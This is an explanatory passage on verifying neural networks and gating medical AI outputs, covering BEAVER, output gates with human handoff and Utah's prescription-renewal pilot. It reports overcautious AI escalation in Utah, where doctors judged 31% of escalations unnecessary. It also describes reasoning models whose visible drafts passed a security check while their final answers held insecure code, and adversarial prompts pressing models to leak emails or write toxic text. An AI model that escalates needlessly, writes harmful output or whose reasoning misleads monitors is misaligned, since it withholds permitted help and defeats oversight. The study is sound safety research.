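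Better verifiers keep track of the shared input by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. Over this range, *h*<sub>1</sub> is never above the line 0.8*x*, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is never below the line 0.8(*x* − 3). Substituting both lines gives

dose ≤ 2 × 0.8*x* − 2 × 0.8(*x* − 3) = 4.8

The *x* cancels, and the bound falls from 8 units to 4.8, which is still slightly too high. Other lower lines for *h*<sub>2</sub> would also be valid but would give worse bounds, so the verifier searches for the best slope.

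The last step is to consider two cases, depending on whether the second neuron is active. If it is inactive, *x* is at most 3, so *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0, *h*<sub>1</sub> is at most 2, and the dose is at most 4. If it is active, *x* is above 3, so the first neuron is active too, and the dose is 2(*x* − 1) − 2(*x* − 3), which equals 4. The dose never exceeds 4 units in either case, which proves the rule for every input in the range, including the infinitely many that testing would not cover.

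Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided neurons could have 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. In practice, the verifier discards a case as soon as its bound is good enough. The bounds also often show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to split it.

No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that show why. Each network encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network's inputs are the values, and it can produce a forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was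 fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no method can do.

### From aircraft advisories to the 2026 competition

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built a version of it from 45 small neural networks. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the drone and another aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues set out ten properties for these networks, each of which limits the scores over a region of inputs. For example, a property might require that the network never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

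Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. At the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds to check each of the 186 combinations of network and property, and three tools solved them all. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found an exact input that violated it in the other 47, so even a network this small can break its rules.

Eleven teams entered that competition, up from eight in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the straight-line bounds and splitting described above and runs on graphics processors. It solved about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, though the share varied widely between kinds of network in Ladner and colleagues' results.

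| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on the advisory scores | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The controller can keep the machine in a safe set | 12 of 12 |
| Generator of road images with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The estimated distance to a vehicle is close to the requested one | 20 of 21 |
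| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 160 of 200 |

The second row comes closest to what an insulin pump or a car's speed controller needs. Those tests cover every state in a bounded range, and the network under test already includes a model of the machine. They check essentially the same property that defines Simplex's recoverable set. An insulin program with a handful of inputs, such as glucose, its trend and the insulin still active, could be small enough to verify in the same way. The proof would then depend on how accurate the model of the wearer's body was.

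Verifiers contain errors too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample that didn't hold up. The fourth-placed tool did this 94 times and the winner once. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They eventually want each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. That program would again be a small, trusted checker, but it would run before deployment instead of during use. Checking the proofs would also make it matter less who or what wrote the verifier. An AI coding assistant wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, under the direction of two researchers over two months.

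Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so the deployed network's output may differ slightly from the one in the proof. Near a rule's limit, this difference can turn a compliant output into a violation. A designer can leave a margin, for example by proving that the output never exceeds 5.9 units when the rule allows 6.

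### Why cameras are harder

For image networks, verifiers usually prove a property called local robustness, which means that the network gives a particular photograph the same label even if someone changes every pixel by up to a small amount. This is useful against deliberate tampering, but the proof covers only that one photograph and small changes to it. A proof for a photograph of a road sign doesn't extend to the same sign seen from another angle or half covered in snow.

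The road-related tests in the competition are also much simpler than the perception software in a car. One set uses German traffic-sign classifiers for images 30 to 64 pixels wide. Most of their internal numbers can only be +1 or −1, and the problems cover three photographs for each network. Another set uses an object detector from the YOLO family. The team that supplied it replaced the detector's main part with a much smaller network and shrank its input to 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object, so the detector could satisfy it while missing other objects in the scene.

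The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many of its inputs can vary as well as on its size. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Some of the verification problems for it let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary at once. The second kind leaves far more neurons undecided.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-10) that researchers trained this way. When trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.8% of the brightness range, the standard network labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of up to 3%, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds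 each.

The road-image generator in the table shows a possible way around the pixel problem. It draws a picture from five inputs that set the surroundings and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second network then estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as one network and checks ranges of the five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof concerns distance, which matters to a driver, but it covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it excludes fog if the generator never draws it.

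For the school-bus rule, a verifier would need a description of every image that contains a stopped bus with flashing lights. Nobody can write that as a range of pixel values. Even with such a description, the full driving model would be too large to verify, according to *Synergistic Simplex*.

One set of problems in the competition concerns medical language and includes a filter with 128 hidden neurons that sorts medical questions. A separate language model first turns each question into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a question, drew the smallest box that contained all of the resulting points, and used the verifier to try to prove that the filter puts every point in the box in the same class. Such a proof would cover every phrasing that falls inside the box, a guarantee that measured error rates can't provide. But a patient's own wording may fall outside the box, and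 the much larger language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

### How BEAVER puts bounds on a language model

A chatbot picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so almost any text is possible, including forbidden text. It is therefore more useful to measure how probable forbidden text is than to check whether it is possible. Wadhwa and colleagues built BEAVER, first posted in December 2025 and revised since, to do this for one prompt at a time. It computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response obeys the rule.

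BEAVER builds a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a branch is never more probable than the one it grew from. The tips of the tree form the frontier. Each tip is either an unresolved branch or a complete response that the oracle has found to follow or break the rule.

At every step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the response is complete, the oracle judges it. If it is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token and adds the new branches to the tree. Researchers call such a run a forward pass, and it accounts for much of the cost. The bounds follow from simple addition:

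- lower bound = total probability of the responses confirmed compliant
- upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses confirmed violating

The lower bound is the value if every unresolved branch breaks the rule, and the upper bound is the value if every one complies. The true value lies between them, so an engineer can stop the search at any time and still have valid bounds.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to stop taking their tablets, and the rule forbids the chatbot to advise stopping. The example uses invented probabilities and counts each phrase as one token.

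| Step | Most probable unresolved branch | What BEAVER does | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty response (1.00) | Expands it into "Ask" (0.60), "It" (0.25) and "Yes" (0.15) | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Ask" (0.60) | Finds "Ask your doctor." (0.55) and rarer endings (0.05 in total) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "Ask your doctor." (0.55) | The oracle confirms that it complies | 0.55 to 1 |
| 4 | "It" (0.25) | Finds many continuations, none above 0.04 | 0.55 to 1 |
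| 5 | "Yes" (0.15) | Finds "Yes, stop." (0.05) and rarer endings (0.10 in total) | 0.55 to 1 |
| 6 | "Yes, stop." (0.05) | The oracle confirms that it breaks the rule | 0.55 to 0.95 |

After four forward passes, 55% of the probability is confirmed compliant, 5% is confirmed violating and 40% is unresolved. The chance of a compliant answer is therefore between 55% and 95%. BEAVER stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, here 4%.

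Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search order reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than BEAVER's, as long as each pass expands one branch. Any method has to expand every incomplete branch above the tolerance, because there is no other way to find out what lies beyond it, and BEAVER expands only those branches.

The search is faster when the rule is a safety property, because BEAVER can count a whole branch as violating as soon as its beginning breaks the rule. In the researchers' toy example, a model writes computer commands and must not use the one that deletes files. Checking beginnings as well as complete responses would reduce the number of forward passes from eight to five and lower the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

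### What BEAVER found in five models

The researchers tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and every prompt came with instructions pressing the model to misbehave. The results therefore show how the models behave under attack, not how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the chance of a compliant response was below 90%, and as safe if it proved that the chance was at least 90%. Prompts with bounds on both sides of 90% remained unclassified. The table combines the results for all five models, giving 1,500 cases per task.

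| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Open | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing private email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 3.5 seconds |
| Writing insecure computer code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 133 seconds |
| Writing toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 123 seconds |

The times are for 32 prompts run in parallel, so a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one or two graphics processors. The 70-billion-parameter model needed about as many forward passes as the 4-billion-parameter one, though each pass takes more computation. The number of passes depends mainly on how many different responses the model is fairly likely to give.

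The researchers also compared BEAVER with a verifier based on sampling. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two were almost equal, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

The figure of 7.6 needs some care, because the sampling verifier was held to an unusually strict standard. It draws complete responses and uses the exact probability of each new one to tighten the bounds. A particular 32-token response may have a probability of one in a million, so thousands of violations may lower the upper bound only slightly. An ordinary test would count violations instead. On the toxicity prompts, Gemma-3-12B's probability of violating the rule was at least 68% on average. If 14 of 20 sampled responses to a prompt were toxic, it would be practically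 certain that the model breaks the rule on that prompt more than 10% of the time. Those 20 samples would take about 640 forward passes, against an average of 595 for BEAVER. BEAVER's advantage here is that its conclusion doesn't depend on which responses happen to be sampled, but the comparison doesn't show that ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

To extend the results beyond individual prompts, the researchers combined BEAVER with sampling. They drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger set, such as 10,000 ways of asking for an email address, and calculated the minimum share of risky prompts in that set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for each of the five models. The bounds for each prompt are certain, but the estimate for the whole set is statistical and applies only to prompts built in the same way.

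The researchers also applied BEAVER to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some developers read this reasoning to judge whether the answer will be safe. When the draft code in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 49% of cases for one model and 22% for another. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

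### What the certificate depends on

A certificate from BEAVER is only as reliable as its oracle. For toxic text, the oracle was Detoxify, a trained classifier, so the proof is about the classifier's labels and inherits its misses and false alarms. If a hospital used a learned filter as the oracle for "never advise a patient to stop a prescribed drug", it would have exact bounds on how often the filter flags an output, but it would still have to measure how often the filter is right.

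BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for every next token. Developers can check their own models, and anyone can check an open-weight one, but a hospital that buys access to a commercial chatbot usually can't. The bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities, so changing how randomly the model chooses tokens would require a new check. Each check also covers only one prompt. A medical chatbot's prompt includes the patient's question and perhaps their record, and there are far too many combinations to verify in advance, whereas a gate only has to handle the ones that actually occur.

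The label "safe" would also be far too lenient for medicine, since it allows up to one response in ten to break the rule. Engineers can set a stricter threshold, but to certify that at most one response in 1,000 breaks a rule, BEAVER would have to confirm 99.9% of the probability as compliant. In a longer run on insecure code with Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the unresolved share of the probability still averaged 15% after about 6,100 forward passes per prompt. At that stage, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance required about five times as many passes.

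Long answers make this much worse. Suppose a very predictable model gives its first choice a probability of 90% at every step. After 66 tokens, even its most probable response has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance in the code and toxicity tests. BEAVER would never reach the end of a 200-token answer, and the lower bound would stay at zero even if every possible answer were harmless. BEAVER could still prove such a prompt risky if violations appeared early in the text. Safe replies are hard to certify for the same reason. In the tests on reasoning models, one model's reasoning ended 301 times in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER certified only one of the answers that followed as safe, because a model can phrase a refusal in so many ways.

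None of the three tasks involves clinical work or driving. The email results suggest that a medical test might start with medication orders of about a dozen tokens, because the email responses were similarly short and the two bounds on them were usually within a few percentage points of each other. A token mask can already enforce the form and dose range of such an order, so it would be more useful to test orders that pass the mask but are wrong for the patient.

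## The case for keeping a person behind the filter

Filters and verifiers both leave some cases unsettled. BEAVER left nearly half of its tests on insecure code unresolved, and a learned filter gives many outputs a score close to its threshold. A handoff sends such cases to a qualified person to decide, so the automated check only has to flag the outputs it might get wrong.

A gate that can hand answers to a person can use two thresholds instead of one. It might release every answer that scores below 0.2, block every answer above 0.9 and send the rest to a nurse. The nurse can read a sentence as a patient would, and can do better than Neyman and Pearson's limit allows by finding new evidence, such as by phoning the patient or looking up the latest blood test. If the decision harms someone, a licensed professional is accountable for it.

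### Reviewing everything, the doubtful cases or the first batch

The most cautious design has a person review every output. In 2025, Google described a guardrailed version of its diagnostic AI that gives patients no individual advice until a physician approves it. A problem that the filter misses then does less damage, because the physician still reads the advice. But the physician's time limits how many patients the system can serve.

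If people review only the outputs the gate escalates, they have far less to read, but nobody sees the errors it lets through. Driverless-car companies also escalate difficult scenes to remote assistants, which works only if the car can wait for an answer.

A developer can also begin with full review and drop it once the reviewers agree with the AI often enough. Review then serves mainly as a test, and after it ends, only escalation and spot checks protect patients.

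### Stop rules at an online pharmacy

Work at Amazon's online pharmacy suggests that recognising doubt can matter more than accuracy on ordinary cases. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that turns a prescriber's note into directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A small language model picks out the dose, the frequency and the other parts, and fixed rules assemble them. MEDIC stops without suggesting anything if:

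- a part conflicts with the pharmacy's drug catalogue
- a part has more than one value
- there is a dose but no verb, such as "take"
- the frequency is missing
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

A technician then writes the directions. A pharmacist checks the technician's final version before the pharmacy sends out the drug, whether or not MEDIC made a suggestion.

The researchers compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million past directions. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which the stop rules allowed a suggestion, the other model made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. Over all 1,200 test prescriptions, it made 1.51 times as many. It also wrote directions for the difficult prescriptions, and its confidence scores were misleadingly high. The comparison somewhat favors MEDIC because it counts no error when MEDIC stops, although the technician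 who takes over may make one.

When the pharmacy put MEDIC into use, near misses involving directions fell by 33%. A near miss is an error that a pharmacist notices and sends back for correction. The 33% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and it excludes errors that the pharmacists overlooked.

### The same gates with and without a handoff

In the August 2026 preprint *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran measured how much a medical gate depends on its handoff. They put five rule-based gates around five language models. With each response, the model had to fill in a "safety card", a machine-readable form with seven fields, including the type of action, the model's confidence and any missing information.

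| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Schema | The card is complete and has the right format |
| Authority | A response to a patient contains no diagnosis or treatment recommendation, and its text matches the type of action on the card |
| Completeness | The model doesn't recommend treatment when important information is missing, and escalates when its confidence is low |
| Tool | Any request to the hospital's records uses the current patient's identifier, and tool results support any diagnosis or treatment recommendation |
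| Metamorphic | The model behaves consistently on two versions of a case, so that removing information doesn't make its answer more specific |

If a request uses the wrong patient's identifier, the tool gate blocks it at once. For most other violations, the software sends the model the rule it broke and prompts it for a new response. After two failed repairs, the software escalates the case.

The researchers used two sets of 200 scenarios, one synthetic and one based on hospital records. In the runs with a handoff, the software replaced each blocked or escalated output with a fixed message, such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". In the runs without one, the researchers scored the model's own output. The table shows the results on the synthetic set for the setting they recommend, in which extra prompts help the model fix its card.

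| Model | Violations with no gates | With gates and handoff | With gates, no handoff | Outputs withheld when the handoff is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1% | 35% | 35% |
| Meditron 7B | 24% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarise their results as a violation rate of at most 6% with a handoff and between 0% and 50% without one, but the highest rate with a handoff in their main results is 4%. The range without a handoff uses only each model's best setting, so it leaves out the 82% that Qwen reached when the gates could only block.

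Much of the difference between models comes from whether they can repair their mistakes. If a well-formed card declares "general education" but the response includes a drug dose, the software can point out the mismatch and ask for a correction. If the card is malformed, the software can't read the fields that the repair step needs. Qwen produced 88 malformed cards in the 200 synthetic scenarios, and without the extra prompts only 5 of its 103 repair attempts succeeded. Llama 8B succeeded in 21 of 22 repairs, but the tool gate blocked 69 of its other outputs outright because they had the wrong patient identifier.

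Malformed cards are partly an engineering problem. When the researchers trained Llama 8B on 1,920 medical examples, its violation rate without gates rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three test sets, mainly because it stopped writing valid cards. Adding 400 examples of correct formatting brought the rate below its original level. Constrained decoding could guarantee the format.

The low violation rates with a handoff are less impressive than they look. No clinician decided any of the withheld cases, so the rates rest on the assumption that every handoff ends safely. The main tests also count violations by the gates' own rules, so replacing every output that fails those rules almost guarantees a low rate. On a separate set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, Llama 8B had no violations with the gates on, but the gates let through fewer than 10% of its responses.

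Someone also has to handle the withheld outputs. If a hospital received 1,000 questions a day and a nurse spent three minutes on each withheld answer, Qwen would create about 24 hours of work a day and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 45 minutes. A hospital that relies on staff to handle withheld answers therefore still needs a good model.

In a larger test, the researchers built 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at three US hospitals and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B. Without gates, the model broke the rules in 24.9% of cases. With gates and repairs, the rate fell to 2.4% without a handoff and 0.0% with one, and the gates released 98% of the outputs.

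An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of those outputs without seeing the gates' decisions. Of the 30 that the gates had allowed, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful and 2 of those as catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. The physician rated none of the 20 withheld cases as potentially harmful, but all lacked critical information because the physician saw only the message telling the patient to consult a provider.

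The estimate is rough because it rests on one reviewer and 30 cases. The 95% interval for the share of allowed outputs that were harmful runs from 7% to 34%. Even at 7%, about one allowed output in 14 would be harmful, in the same test where the violation rate was 0.0%. The five harmful outputs broke none of the gates' rules, so a clinician who saw only escalated cases would never have seen them. This is the most serious difficulty for the argument that a gate need only recognise doubt. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict which outputs were risky, but its AUC was only 0.63 and it added nothing to the fixed rules.

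### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a handoff with real patients and plans to reduce it over time. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 permitted drugs, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives, and excludes controlled substances. The system can extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

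The patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The software compares these details with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It sends the request to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the answers fall outside clinical guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

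US law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic for these renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI handled. That weakens the argument that a licensed person is accountable for each decision, although patients keep their right to sue. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

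Under the agreement, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before these reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with the escalated cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, instead described the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug.

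TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports figures from the state's data sheet for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and the doctors judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

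| | Doctor found renewal appropriate or escalation unnecessary | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |

If the doctors' judgements count as the right answers, the AI had a false-block rate of about 12% and a miss rate of 25%, meaning it recommended renewal for a quarter of the requests that a doctor thought needed more attention. A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have been harmful, but the miss rate is less reassuring than the 91% agreement.

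Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. After that review, at least one doctor had accepted the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases, which would cut the miss rate to about 10%. But the second review could only raise the acceptance rate, because it covered only the first doctor's objections. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent review.

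An earlier status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It rates the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. It also says the office had little evidence yet on whether patients benefited.

In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a new clinical decision because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to push for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

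The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. This is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't cover the last one, when doctors will check only a sample. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

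The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposes tighter rules. It recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, other medicines and planned procedures, and refer the case to a doctor if any answer is yes. The memorandum also proposes deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

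The same memorandum questions whether ordinary renewals get the careful review that the Board describes. It notes that in many clinics a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can also supply some emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. But it concedes that these comparisons aren't a complete defence, because a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person.

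Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the launch. In July, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

### How well people check

A person who reviews blocked outputs can release a dangerous one by mistake. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives a million answers, the filter blocked 19,980 good answers and 950 of the 1,000 violations. Suppose a nurse reviews everything it blocks, releases all the good answers and mistakenly releases 10% of the violations. Patients get 19,980 more good answers, but they also see 145 unsafe ones instead of 50.

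Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.3 would help a little. The filter would miss 10 violations and the nurse would release 99, so 109 would get through. But the nurse would review 120,870 answers, which takes about 4,000 hours at two minutes each, and only one in 122 would be a violation. People who see mostly harmless cases tend to start approving them by habit. Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance on a machine's suggestions automation bias.

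Warnings that are nearly always wrong cause the opposite habit, dismissing them, which may help to explain the 90% override rate that Zheng and colleagues give for untailored drug alerts. Even a perfect reviewer would override more than 95% of the blocks in the chatbot example, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless alerts may dismiss the important one too. Hospital infusion pumps deal with this by using two kinds of limit. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning but must reprogram a dose that exceeds a hard limit.

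Some evidence is more favourable to human checking. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation of intensive care in which clinicians reliably caught unsafe AI recommendations, and a study in which pharmacists working with a language model detected serious harm 1.5 times as well as pharmacists working alone. The simulation is more relevant to a handoff because it tested whether people catch the AI's errors, while the pharmacist study tested whether AI helps people find errors. However, clinicians in a simulation may be more alert than someone at the end of a long shift.

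Results from tests on past records may not carry over to daily work either. MEDIC also warns technicians when the directions they type differ from the prescriber's note. These warnings caught 95% of known past errors, but Pais and colleagues report that they didn't match that figure in the working pharmacy. They attribute the gap partly to unpredictable human behaviour.

A reviewer also needs information that the AI doesn't have. Utah's doctors judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the request could look routine to the doctor as well. The patient's regular doctor might notice the problem, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert that doctor to a renewal. The company does send its data to Surescripts, where other clinics can find it.

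Reviewers do not always agree on the right answer either. In Utah, a second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases that the first had questioned. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This is encouraging if they decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, but if they see it first, they may simply be following it.

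A hospital could test its reviewers the way it tests a filter, by adding known violations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers release. Utah's agreement instead requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI, but a doctor who approved every recommended renewal without reading it would agree with the AI on every one.

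## Can the rule be written down and checked?

Enforcing an output rule requires knowing what counts as a violation. A proven checker needs a formula, a learned filter needs labelled examples, and a doctor reviewing prescription renewals needs a standard for judging them. A gate can apply a rule only if the rule is of an enforceable kind, someone can turn it into logic without changing its meaning, and the gate receives the facts that the rule mentions.

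### Rules that a gate can enforce

Schneider's stopping monitor can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's edit automata are monitors that can enforce more, because they can hold an action back and release it later. Ray illustrates this with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The rule isn't a safety property, because a missing confirmation might still arrive. An edit automaton enforces it by storing each payment and sending it only when the confirmation comes. If none comes, the payment never goes out and the rule still holds.

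This works only if the payment can wait. Ray shows that a gate can't enforce the rule if it has to allow or refuse each payment immediately. A transparent gate has to let the payment through if a confirmation will follow, because the run then complies, and a sound gate has to stop it if none will. The gate can't distinguish these cases when it has to decide, and it can't take the money back afterward.

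Ray's general theorem covers any gate that must decide before an irreversible action. Such a gate can be both sound and transparent for exactly the safety properties its memory can track. For example, a gate that can store names but can't add numbers can't enforce a dose cap, even though a dose cap is a safety property. The theorem still holds if the gate can replace a bad action with a better one or make random choices. It guarantees nothing about a gate that hands the decision to a person who might get it wrong.

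Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing, so hospitals measure its level in the blood after a dose. The rule "a blood test must eventually follow every dose" has the same form as the payment rule, but holding back the dose until the test is done would make no sense, because the test measures the drug after it is given. The hospital could instead write "no second dose until the first test result is in". This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by refusing the second dose. But it is a weaker rule, since a patient who needs only one dose might never have the test.

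The theorem strengthens the case for a small checker by identifying which rules engineers can promise to enforce fully. It weakens that case for rules that impose a duty to act, where a system that checks the whole plan before the first step, as Soteria does, has an advantage.

### Rules that a program can analyse

A hospital with hundreds of rules would also want to know whether each one can ever fire, because a rule that can never fire has no recorded violations, just like a rule that everyone obeys. Suppose a policy blocks a drug only if the patient has taken more than 4 grams today and has taken no doses today. These conditions can't both be true, but they could easily end up on different pages of a long policy, where the contradiction is harder to notice.

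Ray proves that no program can find every such mistake if the rule language is too powerful. Two counters are enough to make it too powerful, if a rule can raise them, lower them and test whether they have reached zero. A counter can hold a number of any size, and a large enough number can encode everything in a computer's memory, so two counters can imitate any computer program. An engineer could then write a rule that imitates a program and forbids something only when the program finishes. Working out whether that rule ever fires would require working out whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

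A gate can still enforce such a rule, because while the system runs it only has to update the counters. The difficulty is in analysing the rule beforehand. Ray describes a restricted language that avoids it:

- Counters can only go up.
- A rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter.
- A rule about many recipients looks at each one separately.

Once a counter passes the largest number in the rule, its exact value no longer matters, so a program can treat all higher values as one case. The rule is also the same for every recipient, so the program only has to examine one. That leaves a finite number of cases. The language can express spending caps, quotas, "log in before opening a record" and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission".

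Some ordinary medical rules don't fit Ray's language. "Never give more tablets than the pharmacy has supplied" compares two running totals. The insulin cap of 6 units in any 4 hours is also awkward, because the total falls when an old dose drops out of the window. The language can handle fixed blocks of time if a trusted clock supplies them, but a cap of 6 units per block would allow 6 units at 11:59 and another 6 at 12:01. The original cap is easy to enforce, and a tool could in principle analyse it by listing the pump's possible dose histories, though without the shortcuts that keep the list short.

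### Translating rules into logic

Hospitals and legislators write their rules in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into a formal one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules for AI agents and concludes that this translation is the bottleneck. Its main figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a language model translates task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with extra training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. If a rule is translated wrongly, a checker can make no calculation errors and still find no violations in an unsafe plan.

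These figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Dantas and colleagues grade their certainty as "very low", the lowest grade, as they do for seven of their nine main claims. The figures come from one benchmark, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a PDDL planning problem describes a starting point and a goal rather than a prohibition. The review also has gaps. One person selected the studies, and when three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten suitable papers that the first search had missed.

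Newer systems do much better on short sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translates rules into temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "until" and "eventually". Two language models, each run at two settings, write four candidate formulas. Software then finds sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. A language model compares these sequences with the original sentence, and the candidates are revised until they agree. On a set of instructions for robots, 87.8% of the final formulas matched the reference answers. After the researchers removed or reworded the ambiguous instructions, the figure rose to 96.4%.

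### What gets lost from traffic law

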